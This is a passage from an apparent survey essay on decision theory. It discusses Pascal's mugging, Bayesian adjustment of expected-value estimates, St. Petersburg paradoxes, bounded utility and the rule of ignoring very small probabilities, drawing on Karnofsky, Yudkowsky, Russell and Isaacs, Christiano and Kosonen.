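| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | multiply by about 907,000 | multiply by about 1,500 |

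Using 13/36 for *v* instead of 36/13 reproduces all three of his figures, so he probably used the reciprocal of the variance by mistake.

Arnauld tells Pascal to refuse a hundredfold return if his estimate is 10⁻¹², but with the correct factor the offer is worth about 260 utils and Pascal should accept it. He should lower his estimate only if it is above 4 × 10⁻¹², which was his average credence in a mugger before he met one. Only about one estimate in ten will be that high. In this model, allowing for mistakes therefore raises Pascal's estimate for about nine muggers out of ten, although Arnauld hoped it would make him more cautious.

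Russell's strange conclusion still holds after the correction. A very low estimate is probably too low, so Pascal should trust the most suspicious characters more than he is inclined to, and the most honest-looking ones less. Russell is also still right that the correction is always finite, so a large enough promise outweighs it.

Arnauld ends by imagining twenty-first-century donors who must choose between nets that ward off fevers and "magical machines" that would help far more people if they worked. Nobody is inflating the stakes to exploit these donors, but they too may misjudge small probabilities, and the size and direction of their errors could determine where the money goes.

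### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky discussed the same problem eleven years earlier in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). GiveWell rates charities, and Karnofsky criticised donors who rely on rough estimates of how much good each dollar does. He compared them to someone who prefers a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating website avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

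Karnofsky treats the mugger's claim as a very unreliable review. Suppose the values of the agent's possible actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that paying the mugger is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of *X* as well. Bayes' rule again weights each mean by one over its variance:

adjusted value = (0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*X*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X*/(*X*² + 1)

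For claims above 1, the mugger's offer is worth less as he promises more. A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 3↑↑↑3 almost nothing. Karnofsky thought this fitted common sense, since a threat to harm one person should count for more than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3.

The result depends on the shape of the prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, gives an example. A charity might do no good (with probability 0.4999), 1 unit of good (0.5) or 100 units (0.0001). An analysis gives the figure as 100. Such an analysis gives the true figure half the time and otherwise gives one of the three at random, so it is four times as likely to give 100 when that is the true figure as when it is not. The 1-unit outcome still contributes about 0.5 to the expected value and the 100-unit outcome only about 0.04, so Karnofsky's point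 holds here. But if the best outcome were 100,000 units and had the same prior probability, it would contribute about 40 and make up nearly all of the expected value.

Karnofsky's normal prior prevents this because it has thin tails, so the probability of extreme values falls off extremely fast. The reply tests whether anyone really has such a prior by imagining a coin that always lands heads if the claim is true and is otherwise fair. If a few dozen heads in a row would start to change your mind, your prior isn't that low. If one standard deviation in Karnofsky's model is worth one happy day, the agent would need evidence as strong as about 7 × 10³⁵ heads in a row before it thought a value of 10¹⁸ days as likely as zero. With a leverage penalty, it would need only about 60 heads.

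The philosopher Toby Ord commented on Karnofsky's post that he too adjusted estimates towards a prior, but that neither a normal prior nor a log-normal one (normal on a logarithmic scale) was right for the mugger. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* quotes Carl Shulman's objection that, under a normal prior, the odds of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the median are one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones.

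Karnofsky answered that his conclusions did not require a normal prior. He thought the important question was whether the prior probability of doing at least *X* units of good falls faster than *X* rises, and he believed that it did under any reasonable prior. But it doesn't under a complexity prior, so an agent with that prior can make every proper adjustment and still pay the mugger. Karnofsky based his prior on experience of what actions usually achieve. The reply argues that such experience can't justify such extreme confidence about unfamiliar cases. Someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere may expect the first southern swan to be white too, but not at odds of a million to one.

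The agent also risks adjusting twice. If the person who made an estimate has already allowed for how rarely such claims succeed, the estimate includes part of the prior, and the agent should correct only for the remaining difference between that person's prior and its own.

### Evidence the prior had all but ruled out

One of Karnofsky's charts shows an estimate of 10 whose error has a standard deviation of only 1. The prior again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the formula gives the midpoint, 5. But an agent with these beliefs should expect fewer than one in a trillion estimates to be 10 or higher. Yudkowsky objected that this should practically never happen, and that if it does, the agent has strong reason to doubt its assumptions about the prior or the estimate's reliability.

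In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky makes the same objection to the agent that watches the sky open and still thinks the Matrix Lord is almost certainly lying. Suppose someone gives a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence that favours it by 10¹⁰ to 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of about 10⁻⁹⁰. Rather than accept that result, Yudkowsky would ask whether the evidence was weaker than it looked and whether the prior should ever have been 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that a person with well-calibrated priors should not expect to meet such a situation in their first ten billion days of life. If the sky opened, he would hand over the five dollars and listen carefully to anyone who could explain where his prior had gone wrong.

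The mugger can reply that if seeing the sky open would persuade Yudkowsky, his current credence can't be extremely small. No human experience has a likelihood ratio above 10 to the power of 10²⁶, so his credence can't be much below 1 divided by that number. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that credence easily justifies paying five dollars, so the mugger doesn't need to open the sky.

Yudkowsky refuses, and admits that this makes him incoherent. He defends the incoherence with an example from mathematics. Someone might give a theorem 50 per cent credence because they can't see whether it follows from axioms they accept. If they then learn of a lemma that probably follows from the axioms and clearly implies the theorem, they might give the lemma and theorem together 90 per cent. A coherent agent couldn't give two claims together more credence than one of them alone, but this person has simply discovered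 something about what their axioms imply. In the same way, seeing the sky open could show Yudkowsky that he had miscalculated his prior, whereas imagining it gives him no such evidence.

This is a reasonable defence for a human, but an ideal agent can't use it, because it has already worked out everything its beliefs imply. The mugger's backward reasoning is therefore valid against it. If evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion would raise its credence in an offer to one half, its credence must already be about one in a billion, so it should pay for a promise of a few billion happy days without seeing anything unusual. If its credence is instead so low that every promise is worthless before the sky opens, it may still pay after seeing the sky open, as the agent with a leverage penalty did.

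## What goes wrong if utility has no upper limit, and does a limit help?

If an ideal agent's utility has no upper limit, the St. Petersburg game leads it into choices that are bad by its own standards, whatever its priors. The game needs only a fair coin, so the agent can't dispute the probabilities as Pascal can with the mugger.

### The St. Petersburg game

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) uses a version in which the prize is worth 2 utils if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, as it was with roubles.

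Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a form of the game in 1713. According to *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), he wrote that nobody of good sense would give even 20 coins to play it. His cousin Daniel suggested in 1738 that this was because an extra coin matters less to someone who already has many. But the organiser can raise the prizes to make up for this. If each doubling of a player's winnings adds one util, prizes of 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 coins are worth 2, 4, 8 and 16 utils, and the expected utility is infinite again. Karl Menger showed in 1934 how to build such a game for any unbounded utility function.

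Russell and Isaacs show that a ticket for the game is not worth an infinite amount either. Suppose the organiser pays nothing if the coin has not landed heads within *n* tosses, which makes the game worth exactly *n* utils. The full game never pays less than this shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than *n*. Since *n* can be any number, the ticket is worth more than any finite amount. Yet the ticket is sure to pay a finite prize, so anything worth more than every finite prize is also worth more than the ticket. No outcome is therefore exactly as good as the ticket, and adding new numbers to the scale does not help. If the ticket had one of Chen and Rubio's surreal utilities, for example, an outcome with that utility would have to be better than the ticket.

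So the agent is disappointed however well it does. If it wins 1,024 utils, it will trade them all for another ticket, even though that ticket has only one chance in 1,024 of paying more.

### Which principle breaks

Suppose the agent holds an unplayed ticket, A. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game, B, and to add 100 utils. Travelling to the stranger reduces the agent's utility by 50. Two unplayed tickets are equally good, so the trip looks like a gain of 50. When the agent arrives, it learns that B has yielded 16 utils, so the swap would now bring 116. A is worth more than any finite amount, so the agent keeps A, as it would have whatever B had yielded, and ends up 50 utils worse off than if it had stayed home.

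An agent that saw this coming would stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs describe a second case in which foresight leads the agent to give up utility needlessly. The stranger will visit, tell the agent which prize A has produced, and offer B in exchange for that prize and another 100 utils. The agent knows it will accept, because an unplayed ticket is better than any prize. Before the visit, it prefers A to B minus 100 utils, so it gives up 50 utils to prevent the visit. It could have kept A without losing any utils by listening to the result and declining the swap. An ideal agent with finite expected utilities never has to protect itself from free information in this way, because it would still want to follow the plan it made in advance.

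Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to a failure of the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or infinite list of cases, each with a positive probability. If B is at least as good as A in every case and better in at least one, then B is better overall. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built his decision theory on a version with finitely many cases. The infinite version fails for the two tickets. The agent prefers B in every case if the cases are listed by what A pays, but prefers A in every case if they are listed by what B pays. The principle would therefore require it to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

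The agent could keep Savage's principle and give up the infinite version. Russell and Isaacs object that the main arguments for Savage's principle apply equally to the infinite version. An agent that violates either will sometimes choose a plan that is sure to do worse than another, or pay to avoid learning something. It may also reject the advice of a friend who shares its credences and utilities but knows more. Questions with infinitely many answers are also ordinary. For example, someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything they might see.

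Arntzenius and colleagues excused the agent that loses to McGee's infinite series of bets, comparing it to Eve with her apple. Russell and Isaacs answer that Eve has no best policy, because whatever finite number of pieces she takes, she could have taken more. For the ticket-holder, however, staying at home is a policy that no other is sure to beat. One could instead excuse the ticket-holder because its earlier self cannot control its later self, but that would equally excuse violating Savage's finite principle, and most decision theorists consider such violations irrational.

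### A game better than itself

Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent has a utility function or even transitive preferences. It shows that no set of preferences can meet three conditions: the agent never prefers one gamble to a second and also the second to the first, some endless series of outcomes gets more than twice as good at each step, and replacing every part of a gamble with something better improves the gamble.

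A game with prizes that triple shows why. Suppose that the agent trades in each possible prize for a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up:

| Prize | Chance of winning it | Traded for an even chance of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 or 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 or 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

Every trade is an improvement. For example, an even chance of 9 is worth 4.5, which is more than 3. But after the trades, the chance of winning nothing is still 1/2, because half the coin tosses lose. The chance of winning 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the chance of winning 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on down the table. These are the same chances as before the trades, so the agent has improved every outcome and ended up with the same game. It must therefore prefer the game to itself.

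The conflict is worse if the agent can also lose without limit. Suppose the prizes are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with the same chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The first two prizes contribute (1/2 × 1) − (1/4 × 3) = −1/4 to the expected utility, the next two contribute −9/16, and every later pair is also negative. If a friend told the agent only which pair its prize was in, the agent would always wish it had not played. If the friend instead left the first prize on its own and paired the rest, the first prize would contribute 1/2, the second and third would contribute 3/8, and every later pair would be positive, so the agent would always be glad it had played. The agent must therefore rank playing the game as both worse and better than not playing.

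This second proof needs a weaker assumption than the first, which is that if every part of a gamble is worse than some fixed outcome, the whole gamble is worse than that outcome. Here the fixed outcome is getting nothing. Christiano found it hard to think of a more basic principle to give up. He suggested that someone committed to unbounded utilities should stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty, though he later became more sympathetic to violating the principle instead.

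### Why Savage's agent has a ceiling

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions allow unbounded utility if every gamble has finitely many possible outcomes. Their conditions are about mixing two gambles at a time, and mixing single outcomes a finite number of times never produces a St. Petersburg game, which has infinitely many possible outcomes. A gamble with finitely many outcomes, each of finite utility, always has a finite expected utility.

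Kosonen shows that if we also rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes by expected utility, any chance of playing the St. Petersburg game, however small, is better than a modest gain. The continuity condition then fails, as it did for salvation, even though every prize in the game is finite, and we can keep the condition only if utility is bounded.

Savage's theory already includes the game among an agent's options. He derived both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, and he let an option be any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. One of his axioms implies that the agent can divide these states as finely as it likes, so it can find events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and assign a prize to each. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, shows that the utilities of such an agent are bounded.

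Two St. Petersburg games, F and G, show where the conflict comes from. Savage's last axiom says, roughly, that an agent that likes F at least as much as each outcome G could produce must like F at least as much as G. Each game is better than every prize in the other, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Raising F's lowest prize from 2 to 3 makes F better, by the sure-thing principle. But each game is still better than every prize in the other, so the agent must also be indifferent between the new F and G. The new F is then both better than the old F and exactly as good as it, which is a contradiction. An agent with bounded utility avoids this because, for any game it can play, at least one of the game's prizes is at least as good as the game itself.

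Other sets of axioms allow unbounded utility. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives one that also permits some gambles with infinitely many outcomes, provided that every gamble the agent considers has a finite expected utility. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* extends Savage's own theory with a condition called truncation-continuity, which admits any distribution with a finite mean, such as a normal distribution. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* also revises Savage's axioms to allow the better-behaved infinite games. The St. Petersburg game has no finite mean, so an agent using these theories has to exclude it from the gambles it considers.

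### Can the agent refuse to consider the game?

Several readers of Christiano's post suggested doing that. One thought that unbounded utilities were acceptable as long as extremely good and bad events were unlikely enough. The combined leverage and complexity penalties would make the mugger's promises unlikely enough. Another reader objected that such an agent has no preferences about the game at all, even in a thought experiment, which goes further than considering the game unlikely.

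An agent that follows Regularity also has some credence that somebody will offer it the St. Petersburg game, or that its life already resembles it. Christiano thought his own credences about how many happy people there might be were distributed like the game's prizes. De Blanc's theorems show that any agent with a complexity prior and a computable, unbounded utility function has this problem.

A simpler restriction would allow only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Christiano objects that this could rule out even his parents' choices about how to raise him. Suppose he could face infinitely many different decisions in his life, each with finitely many outcomes. His parents' choices affected what he would do in all of them, so their gamble had infinitely many outcomes. If instead the whole world can turn out in only finitely many ways, one of them is the best, so utility has an upper limit.

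The Countable Sure Thing Principle still allows some infinite goods. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, for whom any increase in the chance of visiting the aquarium outweighs any chance of visiting the park. Her utilities are pairs of numbers, each with a limit, and she looks at the second number only to break ties in the first. An agent like Maggie could use the first number for salvation and the second for earthly life, so the principle doesn't rule out Pascal's wager. But it forbids an endless series of goods that are each infinitely better than the last, because an agent could combine them into another St. Petersburg game. Someone who kept describing infinitely better goods to an agent who follows the principle would eventually reach a highest kind.

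### How a ceiling stops the mugger

Suppose that Pascal values *x* extra happy days at:

u(*x*) = *x* ÷ (*x* + 10⁶)

Zero extra days have a utility of 0, a million have a utility of 1/2, and no number of days has a utility as high as 1. The wallet is worth one day, so keeping it gives him a utility of 1/1,000,001, or about 10⁻⁶. If his credence in the mugger's promise is *p*, handing the wallet over gives him an expected utility of *p* × u(*x*), which is always less than *p*. So if *p* is below about one in a million, he should keep the wallet however many days the mugger promises. Bostrom's Pascal, whose credence is 10⁻¹⁶, would keep his even if the mugger offered 3↑↑↑↑3 days.

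At higher credences the mugging still works, though the mugger has to offer more than he would if Pascal valued every day equally:

| Pascal's credence | Days that make the trade fair, if all days count equally | Days that make it fair under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 111,111 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 909,091 | 909,091 | 10 million |
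| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | no number is enough |

Utility also needs a lower limit to handle threats. An agent whose utility has only an upper limit would refuse Bostrom's mugger, who promises a reward, but pay Yudkowsky's, who threatens harm. Using *x* ÷ (|*x*| + 10⁶) for bad days as well as good ones sets the lower limit at −1.

The general rule covers promises, threats and any mixture of the two. Let *c* be the utility that the agent loses by paying a liar, and let *U* and *L* be its ceiling and floor. If the mugger is honest, the most that paying can be better than refusing is *U* − *L*, the distance from the worst possible outcome to the best. If he is lying, paying loses *c*. So:

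expected gain from paying ≤ *p* × (*U* − *L*) − (1 − *p*) × *c*

For small credences, this is negative whenever *p* is below about *c*/(*U* − *L*). With a ceiling of 1 and a floor of −1, a mugger who promises paradise if the agent hands over the wallet and threatens hell if it refuses can succeed when the agent's credence is about one in two million, half of what a promise alone requires.

The same rule limits how much a mugger can take. Kosonen points out that a bounded agent is still somewhat vulnerable, because a tiny chance of the best possible outcome is worth something. On the curve above, an agent with credence *p* will give up at most about *p* × 10⁶ days for any single promise, though a mugger who kept coming back could take more. The limit for one promise is about nine millionths of a second of happy life at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, and nearly three years at a credence of one in 1,000.

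### Where should the ceiling be?

The arguments from Savage's axioms and from the St. Petersburg game imply that utility has an upper limit, but they don't determine how high it is. A very high limit gives no protection. If we replace 10⁶ in Pascal's utility function with 10²⁰, he will again pay for about 10¹⁶ happy days, as he did when his utility was unbounded.

Kosonen illustrates the danger with a dialogue called "Pascal's Hell". Satan offers to toss a coin every fifty years. If it ever lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets like Earth. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next toss. Over 20 million tosses, the chance of at least one head is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts, and almost certainly condemns everyone on Earth to a billion years of pain. This can happen even if his utility is bounded, as long as the bound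 is high enough.

If the limit is low, the agent gives up good chances of enormous gains. On the first curve, Pascal would rather have a million extra days (about 2,700 years) for certain than a 49 per cent chance of any longer life. He would also choose 99 million days for certain over a 98 per cent chance of living happily forever. Some philosophers call this timidity.

There is a middle ground between these two extremes. To resist promises at a credence of *p*, the agent must value the best possible outcome at no more than about 1/*p* times what the mugger asks for. For Bostrom's Pascal, that allows an outcome worth 10¹⁶ happy days, or about 27 trillion years. He could replace 10⁶ with 10¹⁵, value each of the first few billion years almost equally, and still keep his wallet. But if a mugger used a good trick to raise his credence to 10⁻¹², a promise of about 10¹² days would be enough to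 make him hand it over.

This makes a ceiling look like something an agent chooses to suit the muggers it expects. A commenter quoted under Christiano's post objects that "the utility function is not up for grabs", because they love life "without limit or upper bound". Russell and Isaacs take this objection seriously. They quote Methuselah, a character invented by Arntzenius and colleagues. He would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided that the life was long enough. His preferences seem perfectly sensible, but they are unbounded, and they are exactly the kind a mugger can exploit.

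McGee's objection is less convincing. He argued that an agent with bounded utility must eventually prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of utter happiness in the far future. This follows only if the bar adds the same utility no matter how much happiness is to come. Pascal's utility curve applies to his total happiness, so he prefers a longer happy life to a shorter one whenever both are certain.

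Intuition is a poor guide to where the limit on utility lies. Most people would refuse the mugger, but Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which one group would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as another would to save 20,000. People who hardly notice a factor of ten may have no reliable intuitions about a factor of 10¹⁸. Russell and Isaacs therefore base their argument on the losses that come from violating the sure-thing principle, and admit that they are not sure what to think.

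### Headaches and lollipops

Some of the strangest results occur when utility is close to its upper limit. Kosonen reports several from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. In one, a coin toss produces a great many happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. Would it be better to have vastly more happy lives on heads if a second person also got a headache on tails?

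Suppose the first option gives 10 trillion (10¹³) happy days on heads and one bad day on tails, while the second gives any larger number of happy days on heads and two bad days on tails. On Pascal's curve, the utility of 10 trillion happy days is already within a ten-millionth of the upper limit, so the extra happy days can add no more than that. The extra bad day lowers utility by about a millionth. The agent therefore rejects the second option, whether it offers twice as many happy days or a googolplex times as many.

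The floor has the opposite effect. Suppose that heads brings 10 trillion bad days and tails one good one. The agent will accept any number of additional bad days on heads in return for a second good day on tails, because its utility on heads is already close to the floor. In Kosonen's version, the good is a lollipop and the bad is a huge number of unhappy lives. This seems worse than passing up a paradise, as in the headache case, because an agent that undervalues a catastrophe may help to cause it.

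When utility has a limit, the agent's choice can also depend on what has already happened. Suppose the agent counts everyone's happy days, past and future, and is 99 per cent confident that the past contained 10 billion of them and 1 per cent confident that it contained none. It must choose between an act that adds happy days only if the past contained 10 billion and an act that adds 11,000 only if the past contained none. Ten billion days already bring utility within 0.0001 of its limit, so the first act can raise expected utility by at most 0.99 × 0.0001, or 0.000099, however many days it adds. The second raises it by 0.01 × 0.0109, or 0.000109. The agent therefore prefers a 1 per cent chance of adding 11,000 days to a 99 per cent chance of adding any number of days, however large.

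The agent could avoid this by counting only the days it might still add. But if it reset its count to zero after every gain, it would then rank the same final totals differently, and someone could profit by trading with it before and after each gain.

### Bounded utility without bounded value

The utilities an agent uses to weigh risks can be bounded even if the values of outcomes are not. Such an agent can accept that some outcomes are extremely valuable but reject the idea that even an absurdly small chance of one can be worth a large sacrifice. Russell (2021) separates these two ideas in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*.

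On Pascal's curve, 10 million days have a utility of 0.909 and 20 million have a utility of 0.952. One agent might say this is because the second 10 million days are worth much less than the first. Another might say they are worth just as much, but that it won't take the same risks to get them. Both agents make the same choices. The second can answer the complaint that it no longer cares about extra happy lives, but it is then harder to understand why it refuses to risk one more headache for them.

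Some philosophers doubt that a bound on utility differs from a bound on value. Kosonen quotes John Broome's suggestion that calling two differences in goodness equal may mean only that they count equally when we weigh one against the other. If these quantities get their meaning from how we weigh uncertain outcomes, the second agent has no separate scale on which its extra days are worth as much as the first ones, so a bound on utility is a bound on value.

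Separating the two causes another problem when the outcomes involve many people. Kosonen considers an agent that judges outcomes by their total well-being, with no limit, and then applies a bounded utility function to that total. This agent violates *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that a gamble is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

The simplest case involves one person, Alice, whose interests are best served by whatever gives her the greatest expected well-being. A bounded utility function has to flatten out somewhere as total well-being rises. There, the agent may have to choose between a guaranteed level of well-being for Alice and a coin toss that gives her slightly more on average. Because the curve flattens, her possible loss would lower the agent's utility more than her possible gain would raise it. The agent therefore chooses the guaranteed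 level, even though the coin toss is better for Alice and affects no one else.

The effect is larger when everyone shares the same risk. Suppose a million people can either have 10 units of well-being each for certain, or share a single coin toss that gives each of them 21 units or nothing. The toss is better for each person, since it gives 10.5 units on average. But if the agent applies Pascal's curve to the total, it assigns the certain outcome a utility of 0.91 and the toss 0.48, so it chooses the certain outcome. If each person tossed a separate coin, the total would almost certainly be close to 10.5 million, and the agent would choose the tosses.

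Kosonen argues that the conflict remains even if people are cautious about their own well-being too. The agent's caution depends on total well-being, so on Pascal's curve, adding happy people elsewhere changes which gambles it will accept for Alice, although nothing has changed for her. Bostrom's Pascal avoids this problem because he cares only about his own happy days. An agent that wants to help as many people as possible can avoid it only by giving up either the ceiling or the idea that well-being simply adds up. Kosonen does not conclude that the agent should drop the ceiling and pay the mugger. She argues that the main alternative, ignoring very small probabilities, also violates ex ante Pareto, so the result does not favour that approach either.

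## May the agent ignore probabilities that are small enough?

Bostrom's Pascal could keep his unbounded utility and his credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in the mugger, but leave a chance that small out of his decision. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this for his own St. Petersburg game. According to Kosonen, he wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if the possible gain is large. The naturalist Buffon later proposed neglecting any chance below 1 in 10,000, because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and reasonable men of that age ignore it.

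Two philosophers have recently revived the idea. Nicholas Smith (2014) argues that a rational agent may ignore sufficiently small probabilities but need not. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should ignore them, whatever utilities are at stake. Otherwise, he says, in some situations we would very probably end up "poor and on death's door" needlessly.

In its simplest form, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, the rule has three steps:

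1. Set the probability of every outcome below a threshold *t* to zero.
2. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Maximise expected utility with the new probabilities.

The agent changes these numbers only to make decisions. Its credences stay as they were, so it can still learn from evidence, unlike an agent that gives the mugger's claim a credence of zero.

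In the St. Petersburg game, a prize of 2ⁿ utils has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. With Buffon's threshold, the agent counts only the first 13 prizes, since the 13th has a chance of 1 in 8,192 and the 14th has a chance of 1 in 16,384. Each prize adds 1 util, and rescaling the remaining probabilities hardly changes the total, so the game is worth about 13 utils. With Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, it is worth about 50 utils. Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise is below even Monton's threshold, so he keeps his wallet.

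### What counts as one outcome?

Suppose a lottery has 20,000 tickets and each wins a different prize. An agent with Buffon's threshold gives every outcome a probability of 1/20,000, sets all these probabilities to zero, and has nothing left to rescale. The same happens with any threshold *t* in a fair lottery with more than 1/*t* different prizes. Kosonen considers lowering the threshold until some outcomes keep their probabilities, but this doesn't help if every outcome has a probability of exactly zero, as may be the case when a dart lands at random on a board where each point is worth a different amount.

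How the agent describes the outcomes can also change its decision. A 1.5 in 10,000 chance of winning a car worth 100,000 utils is above the threshold, so the agent values it at 15 utils. But if the car is equally likely to be red or blue, and the agent lists "a red car" and "a blue car" as separate outcomes, each has a chance of 0.75 in 10,000. Both are below the threshold, so the agent ignores them.

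Kosonen's remedy is to treat outcomes as the same if the agent is indifferent between them. This works if the agent doesn't care about the colour. But if the agent prefers red by one util, the outcomes count as different again, and a chance worth 15 utils becomes worth nothing.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers this dependence on description unavoidable. He adds that the agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both are below the threshold. With Buffon's threshold, for example, the agent would accept a 1 in 11,000 chance of death rather than a 1 in a billion chance if doing so saved a penny.

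### Small risks in large numbers

Risks just below the threshold can add up. Suppose an agent values its life at a million utils and can gain 1 util by running a risk of death of just under 1 in 10,000. It counts the risk as zero and accepts. If it accepts a thousand such offers, its chance of dying is about:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

It has given up an expected 95,000 utils to gain at most 1,000.

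In 2016, Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem of this kind against Smith for choices spread over time. Smith and Monton replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. It would then see a 9.5 per cent chance of death and refuse the whole series.

This seems the right answer about the risks, but it makes Pascal vulnerable to mugging again. His credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is a fifth of Monton's threshold. If he expects to meet six independent muggers with similar offers and evaluates them together, the chance that at least one is honest is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is above the threshold. He can no longer ignore that chance, and since his utility is unbounded, he pays all six. Muggings seem no less similar to one another than a series of small risks, so it would be hard for a defender to justify evaluating only the risks together.

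Risks can also add up across people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. Suppose the falling bullet is certain to hit one of the 100,000 people there. Each person's risk is 1 in 100,000, so an agent with Buffon's threshold judges the shot to be better for everyone. But when the agent considers the crowd as a whole, the injury is certain and the shot is plainly wrong. Ignoring small probabilities therefore conflicts with *ex ante* Pareto.

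In another example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires, although together they would probably have stopped the asteroid. An operator could instead consider whether the whole group's chance of success is large enough. But the operator's decision would then depend on how many other systems exist, including any that the operator can't influence.

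### Repairing the rule

The simple rule also leads the agent to pass up free chances. It is indifferent between nothing and a 1 in 20,000 chance of a million dollars, although the chance costs nothing. Kosonen therefore considers using ignored outcomes to break ties. This fixes the example but not the underlying fault. Suppose that a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, that the threshold is 3 per cent, and that a dollar is worth 1 util:

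| Number drawn | Chance | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 49% | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | 1% | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 52 to 100 | 49% | $0 | $0 |

B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. But the agent ignores the $100 prize in both. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 makes A worth 10 × 0.50/0.99, or $5.05, and B worth 10 × 0.49/0.98, or $5.00. These values differ, so a tie-breaking rule doesn't apply, and the agent chooses A.

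It could instead ignore improbable states of the world, such as "the machine draws 50". A and B then tie at $5 and the tie-breaker favours B. However, this version can make preferences run in a circle. Let the threshold be 2 per cent, and consider three options:

- X pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Y always pays $10.
- Z pays $1,000 if the number is 1, and otherwise $1.

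The agent prefers X to Y, because drawing 1 or 2 has a chance of 2 per cent and X is worth $20. It prefers Y to Z, because it ignores the 1 per cent chance of drawing 1. But it also prefers Z to X. The difference between Z and X depends on whether the number is 1 or 2, so the agent treats these as separate states and ignores both. That leaves a choice between $1 and nothing. If the agent compares all three options at once, it picks Y, though it would reject Y if Z were unavailable. Comparing each option with a fixed baseline, such as getting nothing, stops the preferences from being circular but brings back the preference for A over B.

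Kosonen finds two more plausible versions. In Stochastic Discounting, the agent finds the largest amount for which its chance of gaining at least that much is *t* or more, and treats any larger gain as if it were that amount. It treats losses the same way. In Tail Discounting, it ranks the outcomes from worst to best and cuts off a probability of *t* at each end. Under both versions, A and B are worth about $5.10, so the agent uses the tie-breaker and chooses B.

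These versions still violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing gambles. Suppose an agent using Stochastic Discounting with a 2 per cent threshold will receive $1 unless an event with a 2 per cent chance occurs. If the event occurs, the agent can plan to take either nothing or a coin toss between gaining $1 and losing $1,000,000. In advance, the loss has only a 1 per cent chance, so the agent ignores it and values the plan with the coin toss at $0.99 and the plan without it at $0.98. Once the event has occurred, the loss has a 50 per cent chance, and the agent would much rather have nothing.

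An agent that foresees this change of mind will pay up to a cent beforehand to make the coin toss unavoidable. It could have kept the toss for free by declining to swap it later, so Kosonen calls this a money pump. The agent might avoid the payment by resolving to stick to its plan. But it would then have to go through with the coin toss after the event, which seems worse than losing a cent. The plan would appeal to it just as much if the possible loss were a trillion dollars instead of a million.

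### Who sets the threshold?

Condorcet set the threshold at 1 in 144,768. He took the chance that a man of 47 would die within a day, subtracted the same chance for a man of 37, and observed that nobody worries about the difference. Monton says that each person may choose a threshold, within reason. Kosonen thinks this may be acceptable for decisions about one's own life but is less acceptable in ethics, where we want to know which option is better. Smith lets the threshold vary with the situation. He also allows that it may not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes, in which case it would not help against Bostrom's mugger.

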